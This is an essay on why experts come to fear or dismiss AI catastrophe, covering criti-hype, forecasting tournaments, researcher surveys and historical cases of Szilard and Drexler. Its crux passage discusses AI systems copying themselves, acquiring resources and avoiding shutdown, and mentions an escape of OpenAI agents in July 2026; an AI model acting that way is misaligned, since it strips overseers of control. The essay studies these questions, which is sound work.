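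In a 2021 essay, Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's account of what its product can do but calls the product harmful instead of good. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term to an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta wants investors to believe it is developing technology with an almost magical power to make people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating its sales pitch. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI.

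Suppose a company says its next model will be smarter than any human, and a critic replies that such a model would kill everyone. They disagree about how dangerous the model would be but agree about when it will arrive. An investor who accepts the critic's timeline but ignores her warning has an independent expert's support for the company's claim about what its product can do.

According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complains that scholars who denounce the harms of technology tend to study whatever is newest and most hyped, although few people use it yet, rather than whatever is hurting people now.

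His charge is strong against a critic who accepted a false promise without checking it, but much weaker against one who did check. AI companies promised machines that could write, program and do mathematics, and they now sell them, so a critic who took those promises seriously in 2021 made a better forecast than one who dismissed them as hype.

### How a forecast attracts money and people

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid complained that Joy had forgotten how people would react to new technology. Sociologists of expectations study how people react to forecasts about technology, and how those forecasts help to create the things they describe.

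Sociologists of expectations argue that a technology has no customers before it works, so its developers have to rely on promises for support. Nik Brown and Mike Michael argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that many ventures in science and technology depend on expectations for momentum, above all before anyone has shown the product to be useful. Harro van Lente described how a promise can become an obligation. Once researchers and funders accept that something is possible, they put it on their agenda, and soon nobody can risk being the one who isn't working on it. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), which van Lente co-wrote, summarises the field.

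The modern AI companies are a good example, and an ironic one, because the forecast that helped to start them was partly a warning:

1. In the 2000s Yudkowsky argued that superintelligent AI was possible and would be dangerous unless people first learned to control it. Few academics paid attention, but some investors and would-be founders did.
2. According to James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder. Google bought the company in 2014.
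3. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI the next year, partly because they didn't want Google to control such a technology. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision.
4. In 2021 Amodei and other former OpenAI staff, who wanted to put more weight on safety, founded Anthropic.
5. These companies hired many of the best researchers and raised enormous sums, and their models brought superintelligence closer.

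By the last step, the forecast had helped make itself true. It had also given thousands of people a reason to want others to believe it, because the companies must raise money and recruit staff for systems that don't exist yet.

Forecasts of powerful AI have attracted money and talent that can help make them come true, so outsiders have good reason to expect powerful AI sooner. But the companies also need believers, which is a reason to discount what their executives say. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers in the field, notes that early hype often vastly exceeds what eventually arrives.

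The theory explains belief in a technology's arrival more easily than belief in its danger. Investors have to expect powerful AI before they fund it, but they don't have to expect it to be dangerous. Danger helps a company raise money only if investors take it as a sign of power, as Vinsel suggests, or think the company is the one that can be trusted to build AI safely.

### The certainty trough

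The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that trust in a technology does not simply rise with how close people are to it and how much they know about it. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, which nobody could test in a nuclear war.

| Position | In the missile case | Doubt about the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Engineers who produced the accuracy figures | Considerable, because they knew the assumptions behind the figures |
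| Users at one remove | Officials and managers who relied on the figures | Least |
| Outsiders and rivals | Supporters of bombers, for example | Greatest |

Users are confident because they see the results without the work behind them. This puts them in the trough, the dip on a graph of doubt against distance from that work. The doubters had interests too. In a passage quoted in a course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare, MacKenzie says that people used the same uncertainty to argue for manned bombers, for cancelling a new missile and for larger warheads.

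If AI follows this pattern, a book that forecasts superintelligence should most affect people who use the models but don't train them, such as executives, investors and commentators. Builders would notice how often the models fail, and outsiders would be hard to convince. *Will AI kill everyone?* quotes a similar claim by LeCun, that people who are terrified of AGI are rarely the ones who build AI models. Like the supporters of bombers, LeCun backs a rival technology, because he chairs AMI Labs, a company developing an alternative to today's language models.

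But Hinton and Bengio developed the methods behind these models, and Hubinger works on them every day, so if the theory is right, they should be among the doubters. A defender of the theory could reply that they do doubt the technology, in the sense that they doubt anyone can control it. Builders who know how poorly they understand their own models would then be the most worried, and contented users the least. Franzen, a technology journalist who has enjoyed generative AI since he first tried ChatGPT, fits this version well.

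A theory that can explain both alarmed builders and calm ones explains little until someone specifies in advance what the doubt is about. Distance from the technology also can't explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, because they were as close to it in 2015 as in 2023.

### A community with its own funders and forums

People who worry about AI often know one another. LeCun pointed out to Forlini that Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Many of Anthropic's founding staff are known to sympathise with effective altruism. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and the company says its employees hold a range of views.

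In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer may read the forum, take the career advice, win an essay prize and get a job where colleagues have read the same things. Members then move into companies, universities and government, where outsiders may assume they formed their views independently.

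This is good evidence that endorsements from within the community overlap, but much weaker evidence about why members believe what they do. The same network would result whether people became worried because they joined or joined because they were already worried. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record people's estimates before they join and compare those people with similar people who stay out. Karnofsky had already put his doubts on record when he got to know the community and became more worried, but he was also learning what AI researchers thought.

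Physicists have their own funders, journals and conferences, and this is no reason to doubt that electrons exist. Sceptics reply that physicists can settle arguments by experiment. Researchers who study a catastrophe nobody has seen have much less evidence to test their beliefs against, so they can more easily persuade one another of something false.

### What the alarmed gave up

If interests explained the alarm, people should not raise it at their own expense, yet some do. Besides Coxon, the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma quit Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", as the New Statesman (2026) reports. (Hinton is a weaker example, since he later said that he left Google because of his age.)

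Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who spent much of his career at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that young people who resign "claim to be giving up money" but keep their stock options. He said they get attention and a feeling of virtue in return. He thinks many of them are naive, and that their employers warn of disaster partly to have an excuse ready when shareholders ask about missed targets.

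How much this matters depends on how likely someone would be to speak up if the danger were not serious. For example, a listener might think there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. This figure and the others here are invented.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who gains by it | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 12% |
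| An employee who loses a lot by it | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |
| The same employee with options and a taste for attention | 30% | 15% | 2 | 18% |

If Jordan is right, a resignation is still evidence, though weaker than it looks. Even the executive's warning doesn't make the danger less likely. Jordan's point about stock options depends on whether talk of doom raises the share price. If LeCun is right that such talk is terrible marketing, an employee who still holds options loses money by calling the company reckless.

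Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's prediction but defends him against attempts to portray him as a novice, since Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies. Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to report what people there believe. Coxon has no special authority, however, on whether those beliefs are right.

Financial interest is a weaker explanation for alarm among academics who own no shares in an AI company. Jordan concedes that Bengio is "a little different", because Bengio works directly on safety. He says only that Hinton's argument is science fiction, and describes Hinton as believing that we have worked out how the brain functions and can copy it in silicon. But Hinton argued almost the opposite in his Cambridge lecture, saying that digital models can share what they learn because they don't work as brains do.

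A sceptic can say that academics want importance as much as anyone, but reputation and money can also make people complacent. LeCun worked for Meta while it was releasing open models, and rules against such models would have hurt the company. His new company will do better if investors agree with him about language models. He also has a principled reason for his position. In *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he told Fridman that concentrated power over proprietary AI is a bigger danger than everything else. Bengio asks how rational colleagues with similar values can disagree so strongly, and suggests that all of them, himself included, should allow for their own biases.

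### Whether the origin of a belief matters

Even a complete explanation of why someone fears AI would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

Sceptics answer that a long run of false alarms is some evidence against new ones. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council discusses AI doom alongside a list of more than 200 dates on which people expected an apocalypse. The list shows how readily people believe such stories, and a detailed scenario may make the ending feel even more likely. But if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to compile the list, so the perfect record of failure is weaker evidence than it seems.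 Most of the people who made these predictions also gave no reasons that an engineer could check.

The sceptics have a stronger case against people who believe AI is dangerous only because insiders do. If the insiders would have been afraid whether or not AI was dangerous, their fear is not evidence of danger, and people who relied on it should return to their earlier view. Someone persuaded by Russell's coffee robot argument doesn't have this reason to change their mind, because who funded the argument doesn't affect whether it is sound.

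## Whether experts move when opposing arguments are put to them

Personal accounts like Bill Joy's and Holden Karnofsky's can't show how often an argument fails to change someone's mind. Researchers can measure this by bringing together informed people who disagree, paying them to persuade one another, and recording their estimates before and after.

The argument view predicts that experts with better reasons will move the others towards their view, unless everyone has already heard those reasons. The reception view predicts that experts will move when someone they trust moves, and will learn little from an opponent whose judgement they doubt. The demonstration view predicts that estimates won't change unless the technology does something surprising in the meantime. The story-and-interest view also predicts little movement, because hearing a better argument doesn't change an expert's friends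 or employer.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to estimate the risks from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. The tournament had four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

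Accuracy is hard to reward here, because nobody would be alive to receive a reward for correctly forecasting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned a few months earlier that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, since feedback comes slowly and few early events are good proxies for the final outcome. The organisers therefore also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, and could score these predictions without waiting until 2100.

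At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe. The median superforecaster gave 0.38% and 2.13%. The experts were also more pessimistic than the superforecasters about nuclear weapons and disease, but by much less. The institute's full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), describes the convergence over the tournament as minimal.

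Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when their forecasts can't soon be proved wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The pattern in the forecasts need not be a mistake, since someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s has no reason to predict anything strange for 2024. The mistake about other people's views is harder to excuse, and it suggests that some participants had spent their time mainly among people who agreed with them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had more or less forgotten that intelligent people could dismiss recent progress in AI, and that he wasn't ready to argue against that view.

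Readers of the results had a simpler explanation: the arguments never got a fair hearing. AI was one topic among a dozen, discussion tailed off, and McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions that have since been settled, so it is also hard to blame the gap on one side being plainly worse at forecasting.

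### Eight weeks on AI alone

The institute designed its next study to meet these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the study, which brought together eleven sceptics and eleven worried people in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants were mostly safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them.

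The sceptics began by reading *Most Important Century*, Karnofsky's series of essays arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views before discussing what might change their minds. The sceptics also questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

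Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if it caused human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
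| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. The sceptics' median rose only as much as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 would move it, whereas going from 0.10% to 25% would take a ratio of about 333, and the sceptics' mean fell.

Little of the change in the worried group's views came from the sceptics' arguments either. Three attributed their change to the new political attention to AI, one had reconsidered how many other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

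Both sides could summarise most of each other's arguments accurately, so simple ignorance doesn't explain the result. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the worried participants' case left out its leading argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics' own leading argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

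The two arguments lead to very different numbers from the same assumptions. Suppose there are four safeguards, each with an independent 30% chance of failing. If a catastrophe happens only when all four fail, its chance is 0.8%. If any one failure is enough, the chance is 76%. Two people could therefore agree on how likely each safeguard is to fail and still disagree almost a hundredfold about the chance of catastrophe. Debating whether a particular safeguard will fail wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about whether a catastrophe requires all the safeguards to fail or only one.

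### What each side said would change its mind

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their estimates of the long-run risk. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on several dozen. A good crux must be informative, and either answer must be reasonably likely. Learning that an AI had killed large numbers of people in two separate, escalating incidents would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%, but the sceptics thought this so unlikely that they expected to learn almost nothing from the question.

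One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance by 2030 and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If it didn't, the worried participants' estimates would fall slightly. Yet the organisers calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resembles part of what this question describes, so it would be worth asking the same eleven sceptics for new estimates.

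Sceptics often said they wanted demonstrations instead of theory. One argued that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory rests on something like mathematics. This supports the demonstration view, but only for demonstrations of danger, since progress in ability mattered much less. The median estimates on both sides would barely change if AI solved novel mathematical problems, although results of that kind were a large part of why Dwarkesh Patel changed his timeline. The sceptics already expected very capable AI by 2100, so an impressive new system gave them little new evidence about whether it would arrive.

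The two sides also disagreed about what some developments would mean. Ten of the 22 participants said that a year of world economic growth above 15% before 2070 would make them more worried, and eight said it would make them less worried. Some would take such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, others as a sign that people could control very powerful AI.

The results also give the reception view some of its best evidence. Among the questions due to be settled by 2030, each side's most informative one was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. "They seem to think very differently to me," one sceptic explained. If superforecasters as a group became much more worried,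 the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere conformity. Someone who trusts a colleague's reasoning will assume the colleague changed her mind because she learned something. But this trust can still keep two groups in disagreement, because each discounts the other's changes of mind, even when the reasons for them are good.

These answers are participants' predictions about what would change their minds, and the predictions may be wrong. Worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of the political response to GPT-4. The answers also depended on how long participants thought. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried participant said that two escalating lethal incidents would raise the risk to 37%. After about an hour's thought, the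 median was 17%, below the group's starting estimate.

The organisers concluded that four disagreements did most to keep the sides apart:

- how long it will take AI to far surpass people in every relevant field
- how readily AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every last person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

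The importance of timing became clear when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the death of half of humanity and a collapse in well-being.

| Chance of at least one such outcome from AI | Worried median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.) The sceptics were nearly as pessimistic as their opponents about the next thousand years, but they mostly expected the harm to come later and thought it much less likely to kill everyone.

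### What machine learning researchers like to read

Superforecasters are generalists, and the people who build AI may respond to different arguments. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns asked 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at three leading conferences, to rate introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

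A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, was the most popular. A recorded talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. The least popular were by Ajeya Cotra and, in last place, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, although effective altruists tend to think highly of both. The researchers preferred technical writing by people in their own field. They complained about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

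Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind, so their results can't show which text persuades best. A researcher can enjoy a text and agree with it because it contains nothing she doesn't already believe. Steinhardt's posts came first, but readers of the study pointed out that the series hardly discusses existential risk, and that an article on a different subject could have won.

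Nor can they show whether respondents were reacting to the arguments or to the names attached to them. One reader suggested giving the same articles to new respondents with the authors' names swapped, which would test the reception view neatly. Gates's own talk ranked near the top although Gates is not an AI researcher, so standing in the field can't be the whole explanation. (Respondents knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, which may have made them kinder.)

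Conversation may work better than reading. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers one at a time and asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended and will have a reason to avoid being switched off. Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Thirty of the researchers said during the interview that human-level AI would never arrive, but nine of them also gave a date for it.

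These are the figures that most favor the argument view. The researchers were specialists, few had sought out the subject, and they could raise objections and hear answers. The follow-up also came before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release can't explain the effect they reported. But "a lasting effect" could mean that someone had become interested in the topic, or even more confident that it was nonsense. There was also no comparison group, and people who have spent an hour with a friendly interviewer may be reluctant to say that it left no impression.

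### The first hearing and the tenth

Prior knowledge may help explain why some audiences change their views and others don't. In Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience, the more people already knew about the case for AI risk, the less the evening raised their estimates. Those who had heard a little raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, those with moderate knowledge by 10, and those who had heard a great deal by 3. The ten people who described themselves as experts lowered theirs by 4.

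Ten people are too few to show that experts' answers moved down, especially as eight of them gave the same answer both times. The evidence for the overall trend is stronger. That trend would be expected if an argument changes people's views mostly the first time they hear it, in which case researchers who test people long familiar with the debate will find almost no effect. But newcomers may also be more inclined to defer to a confident speaker. Their confidence in their answers rose more than anyone else's after an hour in which they heard one author and a moderator.

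Familiarity did not predict how worried the Harvard audience was before the talk. In Severin Field's 2025 survey of people with a background in machine learning, by contrast, those who knew concepts such as instrumental convergence tended to be more concerned. The difference may be due to who took part. People who know nothing about AI risk but attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are probably worried already, whereas Field's sample included people with no particular interest in the subject. If so, the Harvard results can't be used to explain Field's correlation.

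### Sooner, but no more dangerous

Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed much larger samples of AI researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and in the autumn of 2023, which allows a comparison of views before and after its release. Between the two surveys, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the year for full automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5% in both surveys.

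After a year of startling demonstrations, researchers had thus brought their timelines forward by 13 years or more, but their median answer to the extinction question had not changed. These results are compatible because the extinction question had no deadline. Someone who is certain that the technology will arrive eventually, and gives it a 5% chance of ending in disaster, should still say 5% after learning that it will arrive sooner, unless she thinks people will be less prepared as a result. The answer is therefore close to a measure of conditional risk, meaning the risk of disaster if the technology arrives.

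However, the median could stay at 5% even if many people changed their estimates, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers. The mean in 2023 was 16.2%, which shows that a minority gave very high figures. The two surveys also did not follow a fixed group of people.

The most recent expert figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 risk survey, are similar, at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. But that survey also counted catastrophes less severe than extinction, so its figures can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2023.

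### Why so few people moved

The choice of participants explains much of the result. The sceptics in the eight-week study had already spent four months in the tournament and ended with estimates below 1%, so the arguments had already failed to persuade them. The organisers chose the worried participants for their ability to defend the opposite position. Even in the tournament, which did not recruit people for their estimates, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts had probably heard the case for AI risk long before. Neither the study nor the tournament shows how a similar exercise would affect experts who were still making up their minds.

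A harsher explanation is that the case for AI risk is weak. One commenter on the study argued that when an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, its supporters should take that as a strong sign that it isn't good enough. The commenter also thought the worried side had more reason to be biased, because if they are right they may be among the most important people in history. But the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the worried side either, so failure to persuade counts against both cases. And if 80 hours of study had shown that the case for danger had no merit, the sceptics should have become more sceptical, but four lowered their estimates and five raised them.

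Rosenberg and colleagues put more weight on differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future usually fail. The worried participants started from what happened to large mammals once a more intelligent species appeared. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI, similarly traces the dispute over existential risk to different premises about what causes what. Such premises are hard to change because they determine what a person counts as evidence. They may also be less fundamental than they look, since the worried participants might prefer precedent on any other subject. As another commenter pointed out, anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because precedent is against them.

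The lack of new evidence seems to me at least as important. Most of the arguments had been public for years, and the forecasters had no way to test them together, so they had only each other's opinions about the year 2100 to discuss. Scientists in other fields sometimes settle a dispute by designing a study with their opponents. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the participants in such projects reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Belief change was far from universal even though these scientists had new results to discuss.

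A careful sceptic also can't consistently think that a large rise in her estimate is likely, because her present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future ones. If she puts the risk at 0.1%, she can give at most a one in ten chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher. A reasonable sceptic would therefore have expected her view to move little over eight weeks, and such a small change doesn't show that she would ignore good evidence if it came.

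### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies separates the effect of an argument from the effects of who made it, who heard it and what else was happening. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning experts different texts to read. Researchers would ask for separate estimates of the timeline and the conditional risk before the reading, straight afterwards and a year later. The four views predict lasting differences in different comparisons.

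| What two randomly chosen groups receive | View that predicts a lasting difference |
|---|---|
| A strong argument for danger, or an unrelated text of the same length | Argument |
| The same text under a famous researcher's name, or an unknown one | Reception |
| The record of an AI system behaving dangerously, or of an uneventful test | Demonstration |
| The same argument as a vivid story, or as plain prose | Story-and-interest |

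The delay matters because a reader who wants to be agreeable may raise her estimate only briefly. All the groups would see the same news during the year, so news alone couldn't produce a difference between them. If an alarming new system appeared, the researchers could also check whether it had a larger effect on those who had read the argument. That would test the idea that a book can have little effect on a reader until the technology it describes advances, as seems to have happened with Joy and *Engines of Creation*.

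Such a trial would have to be much larger than Field's, in which 87 people answered questions after reading one of three short passages. Suppose 20% of people would raise their estimates after reading an unrelated text. With 29 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect an argument's effect only if it raised that share to about 55%. Detecting a rise to 35% would take about 140 people per group. Eight groups of that size would require about 1,100 experts, fewer than half the number who answered the 2023 survey of AI authors.

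Another group could discuss the argument with an AI system instead of reading it. Earlier experiments found that talking with an AI system that presents evidence against a person's particular conspiracy theory substantially and durably weakens their belief in it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that this works even when people think they are talking to a human. AI risk is a harder case because the system would have no settled body of facts to present. But the system could answer each expert's own objections, as Gates did in the interviews, and could argue for either side. The best people to recruit would be new doctoral students and engineers who have just moved into the field, before they have heard the arguments so often that hearing them again makes no difference.

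## Whether a text can persuade experts before the technology exists

Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study of AI risk often said they wanted demonstrations instead of theory. If most experts are like that, we would expect them to stay calm about a technology until there is something to see. Nuclear energy, nanotechnology and mirror bacteria test this prediction, because somebody described the danger of each in print long before anyone could build the technology.

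### Leo Szilard and *The World Set Free*

In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, a scientist discovers artificial radioactivity in 1933, industry learns to use atomic energy, and in 1956 a world war breaks out in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in Berlin in 1932. He says in *Reminiscences* (1968) that it made a very great impression on him but that he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction".

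In September 1933 Szilard, then a refugee in London, read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of industrial atomic energy as moonshine. While crossing a street, Szilard thought of a way it could work. If an atom splits when it absorbs one neutron and gives off two, those two can split two more atoms, which give off four neutrons, and so on. About eighty doublings would split nearly a kilogram of uranium, the element that turned out to work. The lump of uranium has to be large enough, because in a small one too many neutrons escape before they hit another atom.

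Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. An error in the published mass of helium led him to suspect beryllium. The physicists he told were not interested, and one of them, Patrick Blackett, told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England". The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to find him £2,000 to test the elements one by one.

In the spring of 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that described the idea of a critical mass. By 1936 he had assigned the part on chain reactions to the British Admiralty, because in England only the government could keep a patent secret. He says he wanted secrecy because he knew what a chain reaction would mean, "and I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells".

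The physicist Szilard was therefore taking precautions against atomic bombs about two years before anyone knew that uranium could split. Defenders of the demonstration view can point out that he already knew about the neutron, discovered in 1932, and artificial radioactivity, discovered soon afterwards. He says the second discovery gave him the tools to look for a chain reaction. But his colleagues knew about the same discoveries, and none of those he mentions shared his concern.

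Szilard eventually lost faith himself. On 21 December 1938, after more experiments had failed, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later the physicist Eugene Wigner told him that Otto Hahn had split uranium with neutrons. Wells's predictions "appeared suddenly real" to Szilard, and he telegraphed to reinstate the patent.

### Enrico Fermi's 10%

Enrico Fermi, who was at Columbia University, thought of the chain reaction independently once he heard about fission. Szilard asked their colleague Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi to keep the idea secret, since it might lead to bombs. Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and could sustain a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. Fermi said 10%, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it.

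Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a chain reaction that would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's rule works well for scientific papers, where the main thing to avoid is an unfounded claim, but poorly for deciding whether to publish results that could help Nazi Germany build a bomb. They also disagreed about the odds, since Szilard thought it very likely that fission released neutrons.

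A cheap experiment settled whether uranium fission releases neutrons, but physicists still disagreed about whether to publish the result. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon. Fermi soon detected them too, but still thought they should publish. He agreed to wait when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, then changed his position after a French team published the same discovery. Columbia's physicists published in April, against Szilard's wishes.

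### What the novel added to the physics

Szilard did not get the idea of a chain reaction from Wells, and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* article notes that he never credited the novel with inspiring it. He also didn't need the novel to see that a chain reaction could explode, because the number of neutrons doubles at each step. In a 1957 letter, he said he had kept the patent secret because he was convinced that a chain reaction could "set up violent explosions".

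Physics gave Szilard reason to think such explosions might become possible, and Wells's novel suggested what people would do with them. In a recollection published by the American Institute of Physics, Szilard describes telling Fermi, after the first reactor ran in 1942, that the day would go down as a black one in human history. He says he saw the danger because he had read Wells, not because he was wise.

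Szilard may have given the book too much credit, because he acted early on all kinds of warnings. In 1930 he moved all his money to Switzerland after hearing that a prominent German banker had demanded the return of Germany's colonies. In early 1933 he kept two packed suitcases in his room in Berlin, and he left on an almost empty train one day before the Nazis stopped a crowded one at the border and interrogated the passengers. He might have kept a bomb secret even if he had never read the book. By early 1939 Fermi also knew that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, but this didn't make him behave like Szilard.

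### How *Engines of Creation* recruited its leading critic

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right positions to bond. Assemblers could build almost anything, including more assemblers. Drexler warned that if they escaped and kept copying themselves, they could threaten all life, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo".

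The book eventually frightened Bill Joy, but it fascinated the chemist Richard Smalley, who read it in 1991. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange of letters introduced by Baum (2003), Smalley calls reading it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". He went on to win a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon, and to campaign for a national research programme. The book changed a first-rate expert's career before any assembler existed, but it did so by making him enthusiastic about the technology.

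Smalley came to reject the machines at the centre of the book. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), he asked how soon we will see Drexler's robots and answered "never". He argued that a machine that places atoms one at a time would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms nearby, and that fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atom they carried would bond to them and not come off.

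Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter that assemblers would have no such fingers and would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes (which build the cell's proteins) already do. Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry, but objected that they work in water and that nothing that works in water can make steel or a crystal of silicon. He said that if Drexler had in mind something like an enzyme that works without water, he should explain this new chemistry.

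Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, and controlling which ones met would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could pick a different one. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together usually gives a reaction other than the one you want, and that the list of reactions that would work reliably was probably "very, very short".

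The dispute depended mainly on how long that list was. If it is long, building Drexler's factories is an engineering problem, but if it is short, they can make almost nothing. Drexler relied on the calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems*, which Smalley didn't find convincing, and neither man had an experiment to offer. Each side claimed that the other had conceded. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, announced that Smalley now agreed assemblers could use enzyme-like tools. Smalley wrote that by failing to provide a working strategy, Drexler had implicitly agreed that the idea couldn't work.

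Even if Smalley was right about the chemistry, he did not rule out dangerous replicators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that his two objections are to building things by moving molecules around, not to self-replication. Every bacterium is a microscopic machine that copies itself using only what Smalley called "the meat and bone of biology".

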